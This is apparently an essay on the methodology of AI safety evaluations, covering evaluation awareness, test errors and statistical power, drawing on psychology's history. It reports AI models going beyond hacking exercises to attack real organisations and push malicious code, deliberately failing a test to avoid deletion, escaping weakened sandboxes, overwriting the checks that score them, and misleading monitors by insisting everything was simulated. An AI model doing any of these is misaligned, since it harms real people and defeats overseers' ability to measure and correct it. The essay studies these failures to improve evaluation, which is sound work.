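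The added sentence tells a model that it is in a test, and a model that works this out from clues might react differently. Some researchers have intervened more directly by strengthening or removing the patterns of internal activity that accompany evaluation awareness, and found that behaviour relevant to safety changed. This is about as close as anyone can get to testing the ceteris paribus clause by experiment, although it requires access to the inside of the model. It also requires the auxiliary theory that these patterns represent awareness of a test and nothing else that affects behaviour.

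A model's good behaviour is therefore hard to interpret. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed case of research sabotage in four leading models. That result would be expected if the models had no inclination to sabotage research, but also if they held back when they suspected a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model had so often said it suspected it was being tested.

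It is risky to explain away bad behaviour in the same way, on the grounds that the model knew none of it was real. An incident during AISI's own testing in July 2026 shows why. AISI had set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

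In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. That belief does not fully explain the attacks. If it did, they should have stopped wherever the model accepted that its targets were real, but it frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. They also found similar results in models from other companies, and they advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

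That advice seems right, but the suspicion is still relevant. A model that attacks real people because it wrongly thinks they are simulated is dangerous, whatever it would do if it knew better, and this may be all that matters when deciding whether to use the model. A theory about the model's goals, however, has to distinguish poor judgment about what is real from indifference to harm, because the two faults call for different remedies. Telling a model that a situation is simulated may also mislead it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems after being wrongly told in their instructions that they had no internet access.

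The AISI incident also led to a disagreement that Meehl would have recognised. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the follow-up tests. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The results are compatible with both explanations.

To settle such disputes, researchers would need to know the size and direction of awareness's effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, complains that Anthropic has published little about either for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic did report that in 43 per cent of transcripts from one set of audits, evidence from inside the model connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. But awareness can change a choice for better or worse, so these percentages don't help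 researchers correct a misbehaviour rate.

Researchers also cannot simply compare runs in which the model suspected a test with runs in which it did not. If the model suspected a test in 96 per cent of runs, only about four in a hundred would be free of suspicion, and those probably involved unusual scenarios. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but said so in only 2.3 per cent of interactions.

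### From a story about deletion to a goal

IAPS also describes a test in which a model worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score "to avoid deletion", although nobody had told it to preserve itself. The observation is the low score after correct working. To get from there to the claim that the model has a goal of self-preservation, one needs several premises that such descriptions usually leave out:

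- The model treated the deletion as something that would really happen, and not as part of a test or a story.
- The threat caused the low score. The model did not, for example, take the mention of deletion as a hint that the user wanted a low score.
- The model was trying to avoid deletion as such. It wasn't trying to stay available to help users, or imitating the many fictional machines that fight for survival.
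- The same tendency exists outside this scenario, in other conversations and with other threats.

Each of these could be true, and researchers can test some of them. To check that the threat caused the low score, they could replace deletion with a harmless consequence, such as giving the model a new name. If the score still drops, fear of deletion is not needed to explain it. To look for the tendency elsewhere, they could offer the model quite different ways to avoid deletion, which interfere with the task to varying degrees. The premise that the model took the threat seriously is harder to test, and it looks especially doubtful for a model like Mythos 5.2, which almost always considers that it might be in a test.

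Meehl noticed that the unstated part of a derivation is sometimes just the ordinary meaning of a trait name. In animals, self-preservation covers many behaviours, including fleeing predators and avoiding heights. Someone who applies the word to a single low score may expect the other behaviours as well, though nobody has observed them.

Meehl declined to say how much a successful prediction supports a theory when the derivation is loose. That question matters more in this kind of research than what a failed prediction means, because in most of the striking results a model did what someone feared. Such a result supports every theory that would have led people to expect a low score, including the theory that the model was playing along with a story. It favours self-preservation over the other theories only if the researcher has stated and tested the missing premises.

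A reviewer can at least keep the observation apart from the conclusion. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of language model evaluation and safety, separates what a study directly measured, what its authors inferred, and what the survey uses it to support. In the deletion test, the score is a measurement and the motive is an inference.

Developers sometimes set out their premises at length when they argue that a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment in high-stakes settings into eight numbered claims, some with several parts. One claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Critics can see which premises to attack,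 as they could with Hull's theory, though listing the premises doesn't make them true. Claim 7, that the threat modelling is sufficient, acts as a ceteris paribus clause. It means that Anthropic hasn't overlooked an important route to harm, which nobody can confirm just by checking the routes on the list.

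## Errors in carrying out a study

A prediction can fail even when the theory and all the auxiliary theories are true, because somebody made a mistake while running the study. Meehl's fourth factor, experimenter error, mainly concerns Cₙ, the assumption that the researcher set up the conditions as the article describes. For example, Cₙ is false if an assistant mixes up two lists and tells the wrong students about the "F". If the assistant tells the right students as planned but nobody becomes anxious, the error is in an auxiliary theory instead.

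The factor also covers unintentional bias. Meehl imagined an assistant who is enthusiastic about the theory and unintentionally slants the announcement of the grades, or notices that a student is anxious and cuts the storytelling short. An assistant may also record the results in a biased way. This fits the formula less neatly, because the conditions may be as described while the reported O₂ is wrong, but it misleads readers just as badly. Meehl left out deliberate faking. Psychologists still disagreed about how common the unintentional errors were, but Meehl thought nobody knowledgeable would call them too rare to matter.

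### Experimenters who find what they expect

In 1904 the German psychologist Oscar Pfungst spent six weeks investigating Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to answer questions, including sums with fractions, by tapping a hoof. Rosnow and Rosenthal (1997), in *People studying people*, recount that Hans did worse in blinkers, at a distance, and when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans was responding to people's movements. They leaned forward a little after asking a question and straightened up as he reached the right number. Pfungst unintentionally gave such cues too.

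Robert Rosenthal began to study the same problem in researchers in the late 1950s. In one experiment, twelve students taught rats to run a maze. Half the students were told that their rats had been bred to be good at mazes, and the other half that theirs had been bred to be bad at them. Rosenthal had in fact assigned the rats at random, but those described as good at mazes learned significantly better.

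By the end of the 1970s there were 345 studies of such expectancy effects, in eight areas of research. In the median area, 39 per cent of the studies found a significant effect in the predicted direction, compared with the 5 per cent or so expected by chance. Rosnow and Rosenthal give the size of the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The median was 0.70, equivalent to about ten points on an IQ test, but the area averages ranged from 0.14 in laboratory interviews to 1.73 in animal learning. Studies with specific controls for cheating and recording errors had a median of 0.48, so some of the apparent influence on subjects probably came from those two sources.

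The effect didn't always appear. In *The Experimenter's Expectancy Effect*, Chow (1994) had three groups repeat one of Rosenthal's early studies, in which people looked at photographs of strangers and rated how successful they were. Chow found no sign that the experimenters' expectations mattered.

A later test separated experimenters' effects on their subjects' behaviour from their effects on the recorded data. In a 1996 experiment, people who had unscrambled sentences containing words associated with old age walked away more slowly than people who had seen neutral words. Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the experiment with 120 students, using hidden infrared sensors to time them and experimenters who didn't know which words each student had seen. The two groups took 6.27 and 6.39 seconds to walk the corridor, not a significant difference.

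They then ran the study again with 50 students and ten experimenters, who this time knew which words each student had seen. They persuaded half the experimenters that the old-age words would slow people down and the other half that the words would speed them up. They also told the experimenters that the sensors were unreliable, and asked them to use a stopwatch as well. The average times, in seconds, were:

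| What the experimenter expected | Sensors, old-age words | Sensors, neutral words | Stopwatch, old-age words | Stopwatch, neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | 6.95 | 6.52 | 7.25 | 6.73 |
| Faster walking | 6.07 | 6.01 | 5.80 | 6.43 |

The students actually walked more slowly after seeing the old-age words when the experimenters expected them to. When the experimenters expected faster walking, the stopwatches recorded a gain of 0.63 seconds, but the sensors recorded none. Without the sensors, both results would have looked like effects on walking.

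The experiment is small, with only ten people holding the beliefs in question, and they received an hour of persuasion, which is more than most research assistants get. It also may not explain the 1996 result. According to Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), John Bargh, the psychologist who led the original study, replied that its experimenter knew neither the hypothesis nor the condition. But *The role of experimenter belief in social priming* (2018) varied the priming and the experimenter's belief about it independently. Across four experiments, the belief changed how participants behaved and the priming did not.

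### One fault in every run

A program that sends prompts to a language model gives the thousandth prompt in the same way as the first. It can't unintentionally hint at the response the theory predicts, as a human experimenter can by leaning forward at a certain moment. In this respect, automated evaluations are much better than the experiments Rosenthal studied.

However, a mistake in the program affects every run in the same way. When twenty assistants each make their own small mistakes, many of these cancel out, and adding subjects improves the estimate. But if a faulty scoring program passes 30 per cent of failed attempts, a model that solves 20 per cent of the tasks will score about 44 per cent. After 10,000 runs, the confidence interval will be roughly 43 to 45 per cent, which is narrow but far from the true rate.

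The researcher's hopes can also affect the results through debugging. Researchers will probably search the code for a bug after a disappointing result, but may not after the result they wanted. The bugs that remain will then tend to favour the theory, even though no program was biased.

The best-documented recent error of this kind occurred in cybersecurity tests that Anthropic ran with Irregular, a security-testing company. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left some of the machines connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither company knew this until a review in July 2026, although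 the earliest incidents found dated from April.

In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company online, and attacked it in four runs. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic eventually counted seven such runs across four incidents, including one from January that came to light only in August.

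By Meehl's definition, this is clearly a false Cₙ. It would spoil the exercise even as a test of hacking skill, because a model might do badly after spending hours on the wrong target or do well by looking up a solution online. In AISI's test of Mythos 5, by contrast, the connection was not a mistake.

The fault also affected more than one developer. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular also ran the environments behind incidents involving Meta and OpenAI's models, and that Irregular attributed the Meta incident to the same problem as Anthropic's. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, describes another Irregular test, in which Google's Gemini models got into three companies' servers. Four AI companies can easily share a mistake because they hire the same evaluator, whereas if four psychology departments reported the same odd result, a reader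 could reasonably doubt that four assistants had made the same mistake.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* partly explains how this happens. The company usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, the simulations have many components, and the settings change from one experiment to the next. Some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, so evaluators can't forbid it everywhere. By contrast, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, said that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

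### Faulty tasks and faulty scorers

Most faults are less dramatic than this and affect only the score. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote a checklist for benchmarks that give an AI agent a multi-step task, and applied it to ten popular ones. The checklist requires that a task be solvable if and only if the agent has the ability being tested, and that the scorer pass an attempt if and only if it solved the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks violated the first requirement, seven violated the second, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

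Some of the errors were large:

- τ-bench tests customer service for an airline, and 38 per cent of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed. The scorer passes an agent that leaves the database alone, so an agent that does nothing at all scores 38 per cent. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35 per cent.
- SWE-Lancer, a test of programming, let agents overwrite the files that check their work. An agent could score 100 per cent without solving anything.
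- KernelBench tests code for graphics chips, but varied its test inputs too little, and overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.
- OSWorld tests the use of a computer, and relies on real websites that have since changed. This broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its browser section and understated the performance of one leading agent by 28 points.

The percentages for KernelBench and OSWorld come from tests of programs and agents. The 100 per cent for SWE-Lancer is the score an agent could get by exploiting the fault, so subtracting it from the score of an agent that did the work would be wrong. Zhu and colleagues chose benchmarks for their popularity, so seven in ten is not an estimate for benchmarks in general. Developers may also have repaired some of the faults since 2025.

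Even a small scoring error can change rankings if the scores are close together. SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix faults in real software and checks the fixes with tests. Zhu and colleagues cite findings that agents could pass 5.2 per cent of its tasks with an incorrect fix, and that 24 per cent of the top 50 positions on its leaderboard were wrong.

These benchmarks all measure ability, but tests of a model's dispositions can go wrong in the same ways. If a website changes so that a task no longer has a legitimate solution, only models that cheat will pass. If the scorer is a language model, it may also be biased, which is a problem of validity.

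### Which theories the errors help

Meehl counted experimenter error among the factors that make good theories look bad. Ordinary clumsiness does this. If one in five of the students who should be told about the "F" never hears about it, the difference between the groups will shrink by about a fifth, and the researcher may miss a real effect. It's less clear that bias does, because the assistant in Meehl's own example is enthusiastic about the theory, and enthusiastic assistants will more often bias results for a theory than against it, as the ones with stopwatches did.

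Faults in automated tests can also either raise or lower the apparent support for a theory, depending on whether they affect all models alike. If the scorer that passes 30 per cent of failures is used on a second model that really solves 60 per cent of the tasks, that model will score 72 per cent. The weaker model, which really solves 20 per cent, scores 44, so the measured gap is 28 points instead of 40. A correct theory about the difference between these models will look weaker than it should.

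A fault that only some models exploit can produce a false difference between models. Suppose a researcher believes that models that program better are more willing to cheat, and measures programming skill with a benchmark whose checks an agent can overwrite. The models that cheat will overwrite the checks and score highly. Skill and cheating will then correlate even if the best programmers are no more dishonest than the rest, and more runs will only make the correlation look more certain.

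Experimenter error in language model research should therefore not make readers more generous to failed theories. They need to know what the particular fault was and which models it affected.

### What logs and reruns can detect

Readers of a psychology article usually have to trust that the researcher did what the article describes, but researchers who work with language models can publish a log of every prompt, answer and action so that outsiders can check Cₙ. For example, Anthropic released the transcript in which Mythos 5 uploaded the malicious package.

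Some faults are easy to find this way, or with a few extra runs. Running an agent that does nothing would have exposed the problem with τ-bench in an afternoon. Zhu and colleagues recommend writing a program that solves each task, to prove that the task is possible, and looking for odd patterns, such as agents that fail easy tasks and pass hard ones. They found a fault in CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, because agents kept succeeding at one kind of attack. The agents could directly access a server they were supposed to reach only through the application under attack, and removing that access lowered their success rates by 10 per cent.

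Errors can be found in logs only if someone searches the right ones. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents because it overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. When Anthropic tried out new automatic monitors that read a model's reasoning, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they were also misled by the model's repeated assertions that everything was simulated.

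A rerun is informative when something changes, such as the scorer, the machines or the evidence given to the model, because repeating a run in the same faulty environment won't reveal the fault. Ulurmak and Kurban call for evaluations locked to particular versions, which would at least let later researchers know what has changed.

Reruns changed the diagnosis of the Irregular incidents. In July, Anthropic considered them closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, arguing that the models had been misled about where they were. In Meehl's notation, it attributed the failure to Cₙ rather than to T, the theory that Claude is well behaved. Researchers then restarted the Mythos 5 transcript from the point where the model was about to commit to the upload, and edited in signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model said the internet was real rose from about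 11 to 88 per cent, but it went on acting outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of runs with or without the edits. In September, Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and behaved recklessly.

The false instruction still seems to have mattered. When the transcript contained an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

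Anthropic had also taken some comfort in July from an internal research model that stopped its attack once it realised the target was real. When researchers restarted that transcript, the model usually carried on attacking, so the outcome of the real-world run had been lucky.

Restarted runs have their own faults. They begin after the model has already taken some actions, which may lead it to continue. For example, a reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of runs when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. Another Claude model also invents the outside world's responses, because nobody can responsibly repeat the attack on real companies, so a model that says it is in a simulation during such a rerun is correct.

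Rosnow and Rosenthal quote the psychologist William McGuire's remark that today's artifact may be tomorrow's independent variable, meaning that a factor that spoils one study can become the subject of the next. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never deliberately given a model a hacking exercise that showed conflicting signs of whether it was real and could not be solved within its scope. Afterwards, it added a misconfigured exercise of this kind to the tests it runs before releasing a model.

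## Too little statistical power

Even an otherwise flawless study will often miss a real effect if it is too small. This is Meehl's fifth factor. He conceded that a philosopher might prefer to count adequate power among the auxiliary theories, but he listed it separately, partly because researchers can quantify power.

### What power depends on

Power rises with the effect size and the number of observations, and it falls when researchers use a stricter significance level. Szucs and Ioannidis (2017), in *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research*, simulated thousands of studies of an effect half a standard deviation in size. At the 5 per cent significance level, power was 0.46 with 16 subjects per study and 0.78 with 32.

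With 32 subjects, power is about 0.28 if the effect is a quarter of a standard deviation, and about 0.54 if the effect is half a standard deviation but the researcher tests at the 1 per cent level. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so it takes about four times as many subjects to detect an effect half as large.

Szucs and Ioannidis also found that significant results exaggerate the effect more when power is lower. The true effect in their simulation was 0.5 standard deviations. With 16 subjects, a measured effect had to exceed 0.53 to be significant, so every significant result at that sample size overstated the true effect.

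### The chemist with the wrong test papers

Meehl imagined a theory that is entirely true, as are its auxiliary theories and ceteris paribus clause. The theorist can't predict the exact correlation between two measures but, when pressed, says it should be at least 0.35 and a lower value would count strongly against the theory. Someone then tests the theory with a sample that has 60 per cent power to detect a correlation of 0.35. If that is the true value, the theory will fail the test four times in ten. Meehl called this a gross abuse of the theory.

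Meehl compared the researcher to a chemist who tests for acids with strips of paper from a jar. Only 60 per cent of the strips are blue litmus, which turns red in acid. The rest are phenolphthalein paper, which reacts to bases. If a theory correctly predicts that 100 substances are acids, the chemist will report 60 successes and 40 failures. Chemists would consider this scandalous, and he would not accept the excuse that psychology is harder than chemistry, because this fault is easy to correct. In his example, about 40 subjects are enough for 60 per cent power, 62 for 80 per cent and 100 for 95 per cent.

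The comparison describes the worst case the theory allows. If the true correlation is 0.5, the same 40 subjects give about 92 per cent power. But a theorist who names 0.35 as the minimum must allow for a true correlation close to it. If a reviewer collects ten studies with 60 per cent power, there is more than a one in three chance that at least half of them failed to detect the correlation.

Meehl argued that small studies can harm a good theory because psychologists regularly count non-significant results against theories. The statistician Ronald Fisher held that such a result never proves the null hypothesis, so one could defend small studies by saying that their failures mean nothing. Meehl answered that psychologists could hardly avoid counting failures, because if they counted only successes, every theory would end up well supported, including the worthless ones.

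A better objection is that researchers can't calculate a study's power without knowing what size of effect to look for. Szucs and Ioannidis contrast psychology with a factory that makes screws to a tolerance of 0.01 cm. The factory's managers know which deviation matters and what each kind of error costs, and they can measure as many screws as they like. Psychologists rarely have this information. Meehl's remedy is therefore easy only once a theorist has specified an effect size, such as 0.35, and theories in soft psychology seldom supply one.

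### How much power psychologists have had

Jacob Cohen (1962), in *The Statistical Power of Abnormal-Social Psychological Research*, calculated the power of the studies in 70 articles from one volume of a leading journal. Average power was 0.18 for small effects, 0.48 for medium ones and 0.83 for large ones. So a typical study had about an even chance of detecting a medium effect, which Cohen defined as half a standard deviation.

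More than 25 years later, Meehl found that only a small minority of researchers mentioned power when they designed a study or interpreted its results. He added that they were naturally tempted to mention it when they wanted to explain away failures.

In another 2017 article, *Empirical Assessment of Published Effect Sizes and Power*, Szucs and Ioannidis examined 3,801 recent papers in psychology and cognitive neuroscience. The median power was 0.12 for small effects, 0.44 for medium ones and 0.73 for large ones. Cohen originally used slightly larger values to define small and large effects, so those two figures aren't quite comparable with his. The definition of a medium effect is the same, and the power to detect one seems to have changed almost not at all despite half a century of advice.

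### Adding runs

Research on language models involves two sample sizes. The number of prompts or runs determines how precisely researchers know each model's score, and the number of distinct models determines how precisely they know a correlation across models. Researchers can add runs by using more computing time, but they can't add more leading models than exist.

A sandbox is a closed environment in which a model can run programs without affecting anything outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for the older Mythos 5.

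To find out how many scenarios it takes to tell two such rates apart, a researcher can use a standard approximation:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of independent scenarios for each model, and p₁ and p₂ are the true rates. The constant 7.85 corresponds to 80 per cent power and a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. For rates of 3.1 and 3.3 per cent, the expression in square brackets is about 0.062 and the squared difference is 0.000004, so n is about 120,000. For 3.1 and 39 per cent, the formula gives 16. The approximation slightly underestimates n when samples are this small, and a more careful calculation gives about 20.

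With 1,000 scenarios per model, the power to distinguish 3.1 from 3.3 per cent would be about 6 per cent, barely more than the 5 per cent rate of false alarms. These figures therefore don't justify ranking Mythos 5.2 above Opus 5.5, but even a very small study would clearly show the improvement on Mythos 5.

A difference of 0.2 percentage points would hardly matter to anyone choosing a model, so there is little reason to run 120,000 scenarios to detect it. With enough data, even trivial differences and correlations become statistically significant. A doubling of the rate might matter, and about 720 scenarios per model would be enough to distinguish 3.1 from 6.2 per cent. The researcher has to decide which difference is worth detecting, just as Meehl's theorist had to name 0.35.

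### Why a rerun is not a new scenario

The formula assumes that the scenarios are independent, so reruns, which are easy to produce, can mislead. Suppose that a model always leaves the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios and never in the rest. Rerunning each scenario would then give the same answers and no new information about how the model behaves in general. If instead the model has the same 3.1 per cent chance of leaving in every scenario, a rerun is as informative as a new scenario.

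Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. To estimate how many independent runs a sample is equivalent to, statisticians divide the total number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs of each scenario and r is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With 1,200 scenarios, 100 runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 120,000 runs are equivalent to only about 2,400 independent ones, and further reruns would add almost nothing.

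Rewording a prompt, or changing the names in a story, creates the same problem to a lesser degree. A detail that makes a model suspicious in one version of the story will probably do so in all twenty. Kouremetis's experiment on cheating had 1,518 runs but only 23 tasks. Reruns are enough to show how a model behaves on those 23 tasks. But a theory about a general disposition to cheat also covers tasks that nobody has written yet, so testing it requires a variety of tasks.

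### Adding models

In a correlation across models, each model contributes one data point, no matter how many times it was run. The table gives the smallest true correlation that a researcher has an 80 per cent chance of detecting. These values use the usual approximation and assume that the models are independent.

| Number of models | Smallest correlation detectable with 80 per cent power |
|---|---|
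| 7 | 0.89 |
| 18 | 0.62 |
| 30 | 0.49 |
| 41 | 0.43 |
| 62 | 0.35 |

The imagined study of deference to users included thirty models. If the true correlation between the questionnaire and the endorsement of false claims were 0.35, the study would detect it slightly less than half the time, which is worse than the chemist's record. Testing each model on a million false claims would not improve those odds much.

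Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, published an unusually candid account of what this does to a real study. They wanted to know whether a developer who chooses a model by its score on one safety benchmark would have made the same choice with another. They used four benchmarks for agents:

- R-Judge: the model reads 571 records of what other agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe.
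- InjecAgent: the model uses tools whose output contains hidden instructions from an attacker, in 300 test cases.
- AgentHarm: a user asks the model to carry out 44 harmful tasks, each with several steps. The less of them it completes, the safer its score.
- AgentDojo: the model works in a simulated office chat system and again has to resist hidden instructions, in 100 test cases.

The panel had up to 22 models from nine developers, all released in 2024 or 2025. Only five have results on AgentDojo, which is too few for any conclusion. Eighteen have results on all of the other three. Wang and colleagues also gave the models two tests of knowledge and reasoning: 500 questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and 198 very hard science questions from GPQA.

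The individual scores were fairly precise. When the researchers split a benchmark's items in half at random, the two halves ranked the models almost identically. On the measures where they could estimate it, the random error in a model's score was at most a quarter of the typical spread between models.

### A trade-off among seven models

Early in the project, with results for seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between models' AgentHarm scores and the share of harmless R-Judge records they correctly called harmless. (All their correlations compare the models' ranks, not their raw scores.) They interpreted this as a trade-off, which is plausible because a model that has learned to refuse harmful tasks might well also label harmless records as harmful.

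With 18 models the correlation was +0.02. The researchers then drew random sets of seven from the 18, and in a quarter of the draws the correlation was at least 0.5 in either direction, about as often as one would expect if the two scores were unrelated. Among seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so the original −0.64 would have failed a significance test.

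By the usual approximation, a correlation of +0.02 from 18 independent models is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.45 to +0.48, so we can't conclude that the true correlation is zero. When Wang and colleagues left out one developer at a time, the estimate ranged from −0.22 to +0.39.

They estimated that the smallest correlation they could detect with 80 per cent power was about 0.62. A true correlation of 0.4, which is respectable in personality research, would have been significant only about one time in three, so in Meehl's comparison roughly two thirds of the test papers would be wrong. A researcher who tested a correct theory on this panel would probably have to report a failure.

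Small panels can also make a weak relationship look strong. With 18 models, a correlation must be about 0.47 or more to be significant, so a true correlation of 0.3 can reach significance only if the sample overstates it by more than half. Wang and colleagues had another promising result among their 18 models. After allowing for differences in the models' knowledge, they found a correlation of +0.41 between R-Judge and good behaviour in fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone or leak secrets. The correlation fell to +0.23 when they included all 25 eligible models.

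### What the knowledge tests predicted

The paper's title asks whether safety benchmarks just measure capability, and the answer depends on the benchmark and how it is scored. R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. Across 20 models, F1 correlated at 0.76 with MMLU and 0.62 with GPQA, while the share of harmless records that a model recognised correlated at only 0.16 and 0.07. Among the first nine models, however, this share correlated at 0.85 with MMLU. Someone who had stopped at nine models could have concluded that R-Judge was just a knowledge test.

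F1 also has a fault that more data would not fix. A model that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five can to some extent tell safe records from unsafe ones.

Wang and colleagues then averaged the two knowledge tests and compared the result with behaviour outside the four benchmarks. Models that knew more did better at customer service tasks for a shop (correlation +0.60, 20 models). After controlling for knowledge, the researchers could not detect a correlation between any of the safety scores and success at these tasks. Their study could easily have missed a moderate correlation, so they were right not to treat this as proof that the safety benchmarks measure something separate from competence.

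In the blackmail and leaking scenarios, by contrast, models with more knowledge tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models). When the researchers extended the panel to 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16. That change might itself be due to chance, because the confidence interval for the larger panel still included −0.44. A third comparison used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Knowledge had almost no correlation with resistance to jailbreaks among 21 models (+0.08) and a modest one among 41 (+0.34).

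### Models from the same developer

The main panel's effective sample size is even smaller than 18, because the models came from only eight developers. Models from one company usually share much of their training data and many training methods, and the company often trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. If a developer's approach to safety happens to produce high scores on two benchmarks, all its models may score high on both. Those scores would look like repeated confirmation that the benchmarks are related, but they may amount to only one independent observation.

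Wang and colleagues found signs that models from the same developer behave alike in their extended panel. After allowing for differences in knowledge, they estimated that the developer accounted for about a third of the variation in the blackmail and leaking scenarios and more than half of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. They don't claim that the developer's identity caused the differences. In the extreme case where each developer's models were identical, the 18 models would amount to eight, and the smallest detectable correlation would rise from 0.62 to about 0.85.

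Two names sometimes refer to almost the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are one underlying model, and that Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. They should get nearly the same score on a test of flattery, for example, so counting them as two models would add a point to the graph without adding information. Pogorelec also reports that when Fable's safeguards block a cybersecurity request, Anthropic supplies an answer from Opus 4.8, an older model. A score recorded under Fable's name could therefore be based partly on answers from a model that is already on the graph.

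Researchers can enlarge a panel by adding older models or many versions of the same few models. Older models differ from one another, but a theory about today's models may not hold for them. Additional versions of one model are the easiest to find but add the least statistical power.

### Error bars

People who publish benchmarks have often ignored even the uncertainty that is easy to calculate. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review did not cover benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so the figure may not apply to them.

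Low statistical power matters more as scores bunch together near the top of a benchmark. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 could largely no longer separate the best models. Telling apart two models whose true scores are 95 and 95.5 per cent takes about 28,000 independent questions per model for 80 per cent power. In Wang and colleagues' study, a typical score on the 198 GPQA questions had a margin of error of more than six percentage points.

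The best-known advice on the subject is *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) by Anthropic researcher Evan Miller. Miller treated a benchmark's questions as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions and recommended reporting a standard error with every score. When questions come in related groups, such as several about one passage of text, the calculation should treat each group as a unit. Doing so more than tripled the standard error on some popular benchmarks.

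Miller also recommended giving two models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one, which removes the noise that comes from some questions being harder than others. In the sandbox example, if the two models' results on the same scenario had a correlation of 0.5, this would halve the required number of scenarios to about 60,000.

Later guidance built on this. *HiBayES* (Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) proposed statistical models that explicitly represent how runs are grouped within tasks and tasks within wider domains, and that cope better with small samples. Bean and colleagues recommend in their checklist that the creators of a benchmark report its sample size and explain why it is large enough. We can't tell from their 16 per cent figure whether anyone has taken Miller's advice, since nearly all the papers they reviewed were written before it appeared.

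Wang and colleagues estimated how much their strongest correlation might change if the panel contained different models, which error bars on each model's score don't show. They resampled whole developers, keeping each company's models together. The correlation, between safety on AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks, was +0.72 among 19 models after allowing for knowledge. A strong correlation was to be expected, because both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. A test that treated the 19 models as independent gave a p-value of 0.0005, but the interval from resampling developers ran from 0.17 to 0.97.

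## The crud factor, or why everything correlates with everything

Larger samples make a good theory less likely to fail by chance, but they also make a worthless theory more likely to pass, because almost any two measured traits correlate at least a little. This is the crud factor, the sixth of Meehl's factors, which Lykken called "ambient correlational noise".

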